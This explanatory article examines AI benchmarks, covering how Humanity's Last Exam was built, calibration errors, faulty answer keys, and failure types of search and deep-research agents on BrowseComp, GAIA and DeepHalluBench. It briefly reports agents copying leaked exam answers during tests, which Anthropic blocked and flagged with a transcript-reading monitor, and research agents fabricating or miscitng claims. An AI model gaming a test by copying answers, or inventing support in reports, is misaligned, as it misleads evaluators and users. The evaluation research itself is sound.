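Contributors had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. An exact-answer question passed only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined these and cut them to about 6,000. The organisers and expert reviewers chose the public exam from this pool, along with a private set they can use to check whether models have just learned the public answers. Reviewers checked that questions followed the guidelines, but they did not have to verify every solution in full.

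About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, so random guessing adds no more than five points to a score. The rest require a short exact answer. A judge model, o3-mini, compares the tested model's final answer with the reference answer and accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal for a fraction. It is instructed not to solve the problem itself, so if the reference answer is wrong, it will mark a correct answer as an error.

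The model must also state how confident it is, from 0% to 100%. If it doesn't, the judge records 100%, which raises the model's measured overconfidence when the answer is wrong.

### Accuracy and stated confidence

The first scores were very low, as the screening more or less guaranteed, and the models were nonetheless very sure of their answers. These are some of the results from Phan and colleagues, with the root-mean-square calibration error in the last column:

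| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 points |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 points |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5% | 73 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (after release) | 21.6% | 72 points |
| GPT-5 (after release) | 25.3% | 50 points |

The five models in the first group all had calibration errors above 70 points. GPT-4o had an error of 89 points with almost no right answers, so its stated confidence must have averaged around 80% or more. But models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in calibration. On Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard, a model with 20.3% accuracy had a calibration error of 34 points, less than half that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

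Scores rose quickly after that. The exam's developers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the record in February 2026 was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5% without tools on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 54.9%. The leaderboard uses only the 2,158 text-only questions and allows one answer to each. Fable's score includes some answers from Opus 4.8, its fallback model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable in June, the fallback was used on about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly on science questions from tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

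Models score higher with tools. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with search and code execution, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's tests. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 64.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro, both with tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that published comparisons often mix results on the full exam with results on the text-only part, so small differences between these scores may not mean much.

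Calibration has also improved, though many models remain overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration errors on the original text-only questions of 40 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 45 for GPT-5.2, 56 for Gemini 3 Pro and 73 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Higher accuracy alone would have produced some of the improvement since 2025. If a model claimed 90% confidence on every question, its calibration error would fall from 85 points to 35 as its accuracy rose from 5% to 55%.

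### One chemistry question and three possible causes

One published question is about a molecule with seven double bonds that turns into endiandric acid B methyl ester when heated to 100 °C. The reaction is two electrocyclizations followed by a cycloaddition, and the model has to give the type of each.

In an electrocyclization, a chain of alternating double and single bonds closes into a ring. As the ring closes, the chain's ends rotate either in the same direction (conrotatory) or in opposite directions (disrotatory). Chemists use the Woodward–Hoffmann rules to predict which it will be by counting the π electrons that take part, two for each double bond. Under heat, the ends rotate in the same direction if the number is a multiple of four, and in opposite directions otherwise.

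The first step involves four double bonds and therefore eight electrons, so it is conrotatory. The second involves three double bonds and six electrons, so it is disrotatory. In the third, a four-atom piece joins a two-atom piece to form another ring. In the notation the question requires, the answer is [8π]-con, [6π]-dis and [4+2].

A model could give the grader the same wrong answer, [8π]-dis, [6π]-con and [4+2], through three different errors. It may have learned the rule backwards, which is missing or false knowledge. It may know the rule but wrongly conclude that light drives the reaction. Light would reverse the directions, but the question gives a temperature, so this is a bad inference. Or it may have worked everything out correctly and then swapped "con" and "dis" when writing the final line, which is a slip.

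A right answer is also ambiguous, because this reaction is famous in organic chemistry and a model could recall all three labels without counting any electrons. When a model reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, the exam's organisers encouraged contributors to change the question, for example by adding more answer options.

### Attempts to separate the causes

The most direct approach is to read the model's working and label the first mistake. LayerLens' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) describes several kinds of error, including wrong arithmetic within a sound method and picking the wrong solution from the right family. This suggests that some failures are slips, even on expert questions. However, LayerLens sells evaluation software, and its list of error types doesn't show how common each one is.

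Labelling assumes that the written working reflects how the model reached its answer, which Nwadike and colleagues warn may not be true. Even when it does, the working can be hard to label. If the model writes "eight electrons, so disrotatory", a chemist can see that the line is wrong but can't tell whether the model has the wrong rule or misapplied the right one. The labeller also needs a correct solution to compare with. Zhai and colleagues had experts check the official solutions, and among the mathematics questions that did not pass the first check unchanged, 66% had a faulty solution.

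An experimenter can also supply the fact that the model may lack and ask again. If the model gets the chemistry question right once the prompt includes the Woodward–Hoffmann rules, it probably didn't know them or failed to recall them. But the hint also reveals which rules to use, and choosing the right rule is part of the reasoning. A fair test would include some irrelevant facts alongside the useful one, so that the model still had to choose. It would also need a control run with no hint, since a model may correct a slip by trying again.

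Comparing runs with and without tools relies on a similar assumption, that a model lacked knowledge on the questions it gets right only with search. Mythos Preview gained 7.9 points from tools, equal to 18% of the questions it had missed without them. That 18% can't be treated as the share of errors caused by missing knowledge, because search wasn't the only difference between the runs. The tools also included code execution, which prevents arithmetic slips, and the agent could work through up to three million tokens, or short pieces of text, which gave it far more room to reason.

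The comparison also misses many knowledge gaps. Before finalising the exam, Scale AI looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search but not without it, checked them by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web. Search would have helped most on these questions. Some of the remaining questions depend on contributors' own laboratory experience, which may not be online, so a model that still fails with search may lack a fact that it couldn't have found there.

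Repeated runs are better at detecting slips. A model that solves a problem in some runs but not others presumably has the necessary knowledge and method but applies them unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, grouped into families of four similar prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt and reached 100% when an occasional success was enough. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related prompts, they averaged only 85.8%.

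Nearly all of these models' failures were on tasks they could sometimes do. Across the 18 models in the study, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception tasks, so most were not slips in a chain of reasoning. A model that miscounts the objects in an image, for example, will reason from the wrong number. Extra reasoning helped much less on these tasks than on text and symbols.

Repeating a hard exam question is a useful test of ability only if a lucky guess is unlikely. A model that guesses blindly on a four-option GPQA question has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four tries (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68), so one success in four is almost no evidence that it can solve the problem. A single success on an exact-answer question is much better evidence. A model that fails every time may lack the fact or may keep making the same bad inference, and repeating the question doesn't show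 which.

Phan and colleagues grouped answers by the length of the model's reasoning and found that accuracy rose steadily up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. Long chains may go wrong more often, or models may write more on questions they can't answer. The data fit either explanation because each model determined the length of its own reasoning.

### Faulty answer keys

All of these methods assume that the official answer is right. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published papers. It estimated that about 29% of the official answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos (2025) adds in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* that the audit covered 321 text-only questions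 and combined a literature-searching agent with independent experts. About half of the official answers had support in the literature, and around 20% depended on interpretation.

The exam's developers replied with their own checks. They had already hired students from leading US universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full. Organisers, question writers and auditors then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. From this, Phan and colleagues estimate an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam. A separate review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, with several experts per question, gave about 18%. That figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

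They also argue that outside reviewers can miss the decades-old paper that an answer depends on, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The first point is fair, and it explains part of the difference between the estimates. But even if only 15% of the official answers are wrong, the problem is serious, because a perfect solver would score about 85%, lower than the roughly 90% that Live Science gives for human experts in their own fields.

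Zhai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain because they couldn't establish whether the question and answer were valid. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong official answers. One of the exam's questions was about speeding up a language model by having a draft model propose text that a target model accepts or rejects. The official answer was that the acceptance rate would be below 1 even if the two models were identical, because of small numerical differences between computer operations. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a model that understood the method would have lost the point.

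They then ran the same models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions:

| Model | Original accuracy | Revised accuracy | Original calibration error | Revised calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

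The order of the models stayed the same, so the original exam was still usable for ranking them, but it was much less usable for counting their mistakes. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points when the questions and answers changed, which means that about 15% of its apparent errors disappeared. On the questions with a revised problem or answer, its accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 points to 28. Much of its apparent overconfidence on those questions was justified confidence in answers that the original key marked wrong.

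Comparing gains on the revised questions with those on the whole test suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a change that could affect scores. The true effect may be somewhat smaller than the table implies, because Zhai and colleagues used language models to find suspicious questions and propose repairs. This could have made the new answers closer to what models tend to say, although human experts made the final decisions.

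Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve. A model with 55% accuracy is marked wrong on 45% of questions. If those include the 15% where experts dispute the official answer, a third of the model's marked errors may not be real errors.

### When models screen the questions

Ríos traces the high error rate to the rule that the leading models had to get a question wrong before it could go to reviewers. A question with a wrong official answer passes this test easily, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Only about 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed. If just 3% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and all of those passed, they would make up about 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers. GPQA is better protected against this, because a wrong official answer would usually lead other experts to disagree with the question's writer. GPQA also selected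 for difficulty mainly by using questions that human non-experts got wrong, so its design doesn't lower any particular model's score.

The screening also raises measured calibration error. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence on each and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. An exam writer then keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong. On those, its accuracy is zero but its confidence is still 80%, so its calibration error is 80 points even though the model hasn't changed. In practice, a model that retakes such an exam gets a few questions right because its answers vary from run to run. Phan and colleagues give this as the reason the screening models scored above zero, and they warn against reading much into small differences between scores near zero.

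GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 all helped to screen the questions, so their calibration errors of 83 to 89 points greatly exaggerate how overconfident they would be on ordinary questions. DeepSeek R1 wasn't used in the screening and still had an error of 73 points. That is better evidence of real overconfidence, but the screening inflates this figure too, because models trained on similar text tend to share misconceptions. Later models may be less affected. Their calibration errors are useful for comparing them on this exam, but a user can't rely on them to judge how far to trust a model that claims 90% confidence on an everyday question.

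### Answers on the open web

Both exams are public, and anyone can download the questions and answers of Humanity's Last Exam. A model may have seen the answers in training, so Phan and colleagues list models released after the exam separately from earlier ones. An agent with a search tool can also come across an answer during the test and get the point by copying it. An experimenter who compares runs with and without tools will then wrongly count the question as one where search filled a gap in knowledge.

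*Humanity's Last Exam* describes how Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, both in search results and when the agent tried to open a page. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript and flag runs that seemed to have retrieved an answer from a source about the exam. It marks confirmed cases as wrong, even if the agent could have solved the question without that source. These measures make Mythos Preview's score of 64.7% more trustworthy than one from an agent with unrestricted search, but Anthropic can't block copies that nobody has noticed, and Claude Opus 4.6 may miss some cases.

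An agent that copies "[8π]-con, [6π]-dis, [4+2]" from a page of exam solutions gives the same answer as one that counted the electrons, so the copying is visible only in the trajectory.

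## How the search for evidence fails

An agent with a search tool can answer a question about Edith Varnholt even if the model learned nothing about her in training, as long as it finds the right page. It writes a query, chooses a result, opens the page, extracts the relevant facts and decides whether to search further. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to a wrong date. Researchers read the trajectory to try to identify which step caused the error.

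### BrowseComp and GAIA

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. As InfoQ (2025) explains, the question writers started from a fact and worked backwards, combining several clues that each fit many people or things. An invented question of this kind might ask which composer taught at a school that later burned down, had a lighthouse keeper for a godfather and wrote one opera, which closed after a single night. Anyone who already has the composer's name can confirm these clues in minutes, but none of them is much use as a search query. The writers also checked that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for five Google searches, and that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent couldn't find it. In a test for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), human annotators who had to try for at least two hours before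 giving up solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they attempted.

The best agents now answer about nine in ten questions correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Differences this small may come from the setup around the model. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, varied the search engine and the number of search turns, and its best combination in August reached 89.0% with Claude Opus 5. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% with one agent and 93.3% with several working together.

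*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of skills with simpler questions. People find its 466 questions tedious rather than difficult. One asks for the enrolment figure that a US government health website gives for a clinical trial on acne patients. A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks which member of one astronaut's training group spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes. The three difficulty levels depend on how many steps and tools the human annotators needed. Level 1 takes at most about five steps, level 2 roughly five to ten, and level 3 any number. Every question has one short answer, so a simple program can grade responses without a judge model.

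In 2023, people answered 92% of GAIA questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists a top score of 64.8% for agents on two shared harnesses. The top entry on the official GAIA leaderboard, from June 2026, scored 93.4% overall and 87.8% on level 3. The leaderboard shows only the best run, so a typical run would probably score lower.

A high BrowseComp score can overstate how well an agent searches, because the agent can often guess an answer from memory and use the web to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* tested models on BrowseComp without tools, with four attempts at each question, and MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once. The paper then introduced 335 new questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model got less than 2% of these right. With search, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2%, down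 from 72.1% on BrowseComp, and the other ten models also scored lower. People solved 31% of the new questions, almost the same share as on BrowseComp, so the new questions are probably no harder to search for.

### From the query to the decision to stop

Many searches fail because the agent writes poor queries. Yu and colleagues call an agent's queries "ineffective" when they are too broad, miss the point of the question or hardly change after failing. In one of their runs, an agent looking for a music video searched for bands with "Saint" in their names, then for videos about grieving mothers, then for various national tragedies, and never opened a page. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to the early part of the search, before the agent has found a reliable direction. Queries from independent runs of the same question also diverged more on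 BrowseComp than on GAIA, which suggests that BrowseComp questions leave more plausible places to start.

Agents also tend to search for their own guesses. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, more than half of all queries were based on details from the model's own reasoning rather than anything it had retrieved. When the researchers removed from a fixed collection every document that supported the right answer, agents that searched the remaining documents got 6.2% of the questions right on average, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. Some of this drop may be reasonable caution, since a model that finds no support for a guess has grounds to abandon it. But the useless results also led agents away from many correct answers they could have given from memory.

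The agent next has to choose which results to open. It may rely on the snippets in the results list instead of reading the pages, which Yu and colleagues call "surface-level skimming". For example, it might see "Varnholt (1872–1940)" in a snippet and answer 1872. Agents that do open pages often open the wrong ones. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same web task to find the first step where they differed. For most agents, that step was opening the wrong item's page in 33% to 79% of cases. An agent can also open the right page and miss the part that matters. In *Why Deep Research Agents Fail*, Sashank (2025) had annotators review an open-source agent's failed GAIA runs. The most common errors were failures to take a needed action, such as scrolling down far enough.

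Agents often fail to use evidence they have retrieved. Yu and colleagues call this "observation neglect". For example, an agent might read in the dictionary entry that the parish register gives 1871, then carry on as if the obituary were the only source. On the fixed collection, the four models measured used a supporting document within three rounds of retrieving it only 25% to 32% of the time. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,243 failed searches by eight open-weight models. The agent had never retrieved the decisive evidence in only 22.8% of them. The most common cause of failure, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers, for example by settling on the first person who fitted some of the clues.

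In a quarter of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because a short answer such as a year can appear anywhere in a long page. Even when the annotators judged that the agent had never retrieved the evidence, the answer appeared in 12.4% of cases. When the agent had mishandled a candidate, the answer appeared in 35.6% of cases, which coincidence is unlikely to explain.

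Finally, the agent must decide when to stop. "Premature stopping" means answering before collecting all the evidence the question requires, and it still happens with recent models. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in an online store designed to steer them towards worse products. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol bought an acceptable but inferior product from the first of 88 pages of results. Agents can also search for too long. *KARL* (2026) describes one agent that found the right answer at step 7 and then ran more than ten further searches, and another that used up its limit of 200 steps without answering. Yu and colleagues use the term "rabbit hole trap" for cases where an agent spends several steps on irrelevant pages or gets stuck in a loop.

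### Two agents on four benchmarks

To count these failures, Yu and colleagues ran two agents in the same harness, one built on OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini and the other on MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model. Running all of BrowseComp is expensive, so they used 100 of its questions. They added 100 from a Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, 103 text-only questions from GAIA and 100 from XBench-DS, a Chinese set that requires repeated searches. They read a sample of trajectories to draw up the error types, and GPT-5 then acted as judge and labelled the rest. Task-level errors are the five failures of strategy described above:

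| Benchmark | Model | No error | Ineffective query | Skimming | Observation neglect | Premature stop | Rabbit hole | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | MiroThinker | 17 | 47 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 17% |
| BrowseComp | GPT-5-mini | 14 | 41 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | MiroThinker | 45 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 42% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | GPT-5-mini | 27 | 20 | 14 | 1 | 38 | 0 | 29% |
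| GAIA | MiroThinker | 64 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 63% |
| GAIA | GPT-5-mini | 53 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 56% |
| XBench-DS | MiroThinker | 72 | 4 | 3 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| XBench-DS | GPT-5-mini | 19 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 75 | 1 | 41% |

GPT-5-mini mostly stopped searching too soon, which accounts for 41 of its 50 flawed runs on GAIA and 75 of its 81 on XBench-DS. MiroThinker rarely stopped early but often used ineffective queries, which were its main problem in 47 BrowseComp runs. It also overlooked evidence far more often than GPT-5-mini did, perhaps partly because an agent that reads more pages has more to overlook. For both agents, ineffective queries were the most common error on BrowseComp but rare on GAIA, where the question often names the source to consult.

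Liang and colleagues saw a related pattern across their eight agents. Among those that made few tool calls, 29% to 33% of failures came from never looking in the right place. Among those that searched the most, this share was 16% to 19%, but more than half of failures came from mishandling candidate answers or accepting one that didn't meet a condition in the question. The amount of searching may not be the cause, since there were only eight agents and they differ in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that making GPT-5-mini search for longer would replace some of its premature stops with other mistakes.

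Liang and colleagues also treat premature stopping and poor queries as symptoms of an underlying mistake. If an agent stops early because it is sure that the wrong composer fits every clue, the mistake is in how it compared the candidates. Telling it to run ten more searches may then produce ten more about the wrong composer.

### Why tool errors need not sink a search

Yu and colleagues separately counted system-level errors, which are faults in using the tools or obstacles on the web. In a tool call, the agent may write something the harness can't parse or name a tool that doesn't exist. In a search, it may leave out a required argument, use broken syntax, enter an irrelevant query or pick the wrong tool for the job. When it fetches a page, the page may be missing, block automated visitors or contain video that the agent can't read. They report these counts for MiroThinker, step by step:

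| Benchmark | Steps per task | Steps without a system-level error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 46.7 | 75.1% | 17% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 61.7 | 78.8% | 42% |
| GAIA | 42.3 | 27.9% | 63% |
| XBench-DS | 43.8 | 62.8% | 73% |

The agent made by far the most tool errors on GAIA, although Yu and colleagues wrongly say in their text that it made the most on XBench-DS. It still answered 63% of the GAIA questions correctly. On BrowseComp, three-quarters of its steps were free of errors, but it answered only 17% of the questions correctly.

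About 76% of the flawed GAIA steps were poor choices of tool, and only three of the 3,145 were calls that the harness couldn't parse. In one of the study's examples, an agent typed the address of a page on a naval history website into the search engine instead of fetching the page. A mistake like this wastes a step, but the agent can fetch the page on the next one. A GAIA run had about 12 clean steps on average, more than the five to ten that a person typically needs for a level 2 question.

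The judge may also have counted some successful steps as errors. Yu and colleagues say the agent had only a search tool and a fetch tool, but the judge's instructions list several others, including a Wikipedia reader and a tool for finding archived pages. The judge could therefore mark a general web search as an error for not using a more specialised tool, even if the search returned what the agent needed.

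In BrowseComp, a well-formed query about the wrong composer counts as a step without errors, but it brings the agent no closer to the answer. In about a third of the flawed steps, a page blocked the agent, which may be more harmful than using the wrong tool if no other page has the evidence. The comparison with GAIA doesn't show that tool errors are harmless, because GAIA's questions are easier to search for and the agent might have scored well above 63% on them with fewer errors. A fairer test would compare the tool errors in successful and failed runs of the same questions.

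### How far to trust the error labels

Both agents are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. An agent that gets 17% of BrowseComp right fails on many questions that GPT-6 Astra can answer, so its mix of errors may be a poor guide to the 8.5% that Astra still gets wrong. The shopping results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that premature stopping still happens, but not how common it is in ordinary searches.

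A bigger concern is that GPT-5 had the correct answer when it labeled each run, and its printed instructions define success as retrieving everything needed to match that answer. In six of the eight combinations of agent and benchmark, the share of runs with no task-level error is within three points of accuracy, and in a seventh it is within five. Yu and colleagues take this match as evidence that their error types are valid. But the match would also appear if GPT-5 used the correct answer to identify wrong runs and then looked for process errors to explain them. In that case, the "no error" rate would be little more than a second measurement of accuracy.

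GPT-5-mini's results on XBench-DS are the exception. Its accuracy was 41%, but only 19% of its runs were free of errors. So at least 22 runs reached a correct answer and still received an error label. Only six runs had a label other than premature stopping, so the judge labeled at least 16 runs with correct answers as premature stops. GPT-5-mini may have known or guessed these answers without gathering the evidence for them. The judge could find fault with the process behind a correct answer, at least on this benchmark.

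A smaller problem is that MiroThinker's labels add up to 106 for 100 BrowseComp questions and 96 for 100 BrowseComp-ZH questions, so not every run can have exactly one label. The printed instructions also leave out skimming and observation neglect, although both appear in the results. Differences of a few runs between cells are not worth interpreting.

Other research gives reason to doubt any judge model on this task. Liang and colleagues asked models to choose the cause of each failed search from six options, without showing them the correct answer. The best method, which used GPT-5.5, agreed with the human label 55% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human labels, because only one person labelled each run. Sashank reports that annotators usually agreed on the exact step after which a GAIA run could no longer recover, so it may be easier to identify where a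 search failed than why.

The largest contrasts in Yu and colleagues' results probably hold despite these objections. A judge that merely worked backwards from wrong answers would be unlikely to attribute failure to early stopping in 75 of GPT-5-mini's runs on XBench-DS but in only one of MiroThinker's. Anyone can check this difference without a judge by comparing how many searches each agent made before it answered.

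### When the task is a report

Yu and colleagues also tested two systems on 100 report-writing tasks from the DeepResearch Bench benchmark. Open Deep Research ran on GPT-5, and Step Deep Research ran on the model Step-3.5-Flash. The judge looked for reports that strayed from the user's request (goal drifting), made claims with weak or no support in the sources (synthesis hallucination) or ignored conflicts between sources. A report could have more than one fault.

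| Fault | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 13 |
| Goal drifting | 51 | 7 |
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored conflicts or biased sourcing | 10 | 23 |

Open Deep Research often lost track of the user's instructions, including those on format, as it gathered more material. Step Deep Research usually stayed on the subject but filled gaps in its evidence with invented content. The two systems produced about the same number of reports with more than one fault, at 21 and 22. They differ in both harness and model, so the experiment can't show which is responsible for the differences in their results. GPT-5 also judged reports it had written itself, and may have judged them too favorably. Open Deep Research had more than three times as many reports without a fault as Step Deep Research, but their scores on the benchmark's own quality measure were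 fairly close, at 0.54 and 0.48.

One report was about whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have a measurable effect on the local economy. A search snippet put direct spending linked to the airport in Rapid City at $295 million, but the report gave $153 million and didn't mention the difference. The report also gave precise job and output figures for other airports, citing documents the agent had been unable to open.

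## How the written answer departs from the evidence

An agent that has retrieved the right pages can still write a bad answer from them. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Edith Varnholt that mentions only works performed in London. The agent has retrieved the obituary, which gives her birth year as 1872, and the dictionary entry, which gives it as 1871, based on the parish register. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes five ways the answer can go wrong at this point.

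The agent fabricates a claim if nothing it retrieved supports it, such as that Varnholt studied in Leipzig. It misattributes a claim if it cites a document that doesn't support it, for example by giving 1871 and citing the obituary. It neglects evidence if it gives 1872 without mentioning the parish register. It ignores a restriction if it lists her works without checking where they were performed. An error propagates if a later action depends on an earlier false claim, for example if the agent then searches for Varnholt's teachers in Leipzig.

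Zhan and colleagues classify all five as hallucinations, which uses the word too broadly, since leaving out the parish register is an omission, not a false statement. Their term "fabrication" is also milder than it sounds, because it covers any unsupported claim, even a true one.

### How DeepHalluBench checks claims and actions

Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, covers these faults at every stage of the agent's work. Commercial research agents show their steps only on a web page, so the team wrote parsers to reconstruct them from it. A language model then splits the user's request into separate requirements, the agent's plans into single actions, and its notes and final report into single claims. For example, "Varnholt was born in 1871 and died in 1940" becomes two claims. The team instructs the model to drop speculative statements containing words such as "may" or "likely", so guesses that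 an agent hedges can go uncounted.

Each claim then goes through up to two rounds of checks. In the first, the program compares a claim in the report with the documents it cites, and a claim in the agent's notes with everything retrieved so far. It cuts the documents into 15-sentence chunks and picks the five most relevant. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another accepts the claim if it is more than 99% confident. Otherwise, a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides.

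The second round rechecks claims that failed the first. If a claim in the report has a citation, the program searches all the retrieved documents for support. The year 1871 is cited to the obituary but supported by the dictionary, so it counts as misattributed. None of the documents support the Leipzig claim, so it counts as fabricated. For a claim in the notes, the judge model accepts it if it is a reasonable inference from earlier claims that passed.

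The main rates are simple shares:

unsupported or miscited claims = (fabricated + misattributed) / all claims

propagation = actions built on earlier false claims / all actions

If 4 of 40 claims are fabricated and another 6 are misattributed, the combined rate is 25%. Another measure is the share of the user's requirements that none of the agent's actions addressed.

Neglected evidence is harder to count, because no report can use everything. The program groups retrieved passages by topic into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the request. An ignored cluster receives a penalty of

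size × number of lower-ranked clusters used / rank

If the agent ignores a three-passage cluster ranked second and uses four less relevant ones, the penalty is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The program adds up the penalties and divides the sum by an estimate of the worst possible total, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean the agent ignored 30% of the evidence.

### How accurate the checks are

Zhan and colleagues tested the claim check on two collections with human labels. It was right on 95.2% of claims from FEVER, which tests statements against Wikipedia, and 87.3% from SciFact-Open, which tests scientific claims against abstracts. The FEVER result probably overstates the check's accuracy, because the small model's name lists FEVER as one of its training sets and the team used FEVER accuracy to justify its retrieval threshold. On SciFact-Open, which is closer to the material in a research report, the check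 was wrong about 13% of the time. That error rate is as large as most of the fabrication rates the team later reported. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out in a total, but a gap of two or three points between systems is still weak evidence of a real difference.

For the parts that no existing collection covers, two annotators reviewed 20 trajectories, or about 8,800 claims, actions and other units. Their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. At first, they found discrepancies in 71% of the units. After the team revised its prompts and repeated the exercise twice, the figure fell to about 4%. The team seems to have used the same 20 trajectories each time, so the error rate on new ones is probably higher.

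### Results for six research agents

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglect score | Requirements ignored | Actions built on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – |
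| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Grok's web page doesn't show its plans, so its last two columns are blank. The first two columns add up to 22% or 23% for Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen. OpenAI's agent cited the wrong source less often than the others but made more claims with no source. Salesforce's open-source agent had the lowest neglect score, perhaps because it retrieved less material, but it ignored the most requirements.

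These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the team chose tasks that provoke hallucination. It ran two open-source agents on about 320 candidate tasks and kept the 75 with the worst average scores, 25 from each of three older benchmarks. It then added 25 questions with no answer. The commercial products it cites date from 2025, so newer versions may do better.

The low propagation rates may understate how often false claims spread, because they count only planned actions. If the agent copies the Leipzig claim from its notes into the report, the copy raises the fabrication rate but not the propagation rate. The description of the check is also puzzling, because the judge is given earlier findings from a store of claims that passed, which would make it hard to spot an action based on one that failed. When Zhan and colleagues linked false claims to later errors of every kind, they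 found that more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run for Gemini and OpenAI.

### A second count of what goes wrong

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for failures in agents' finished reports. Their benchmark, FINDER, has 100 research tasks with detailed instructions and 419 checklist items, such as whether a paper on misinformation criticises the methods of the studies it cites. They derived DEFT, a list of 14 kinds of failure, from about 1,000 reports. Five language models proposed labels, which the team merged into 51 concepts, and human experts helped reduce these to 14 over three rounds.

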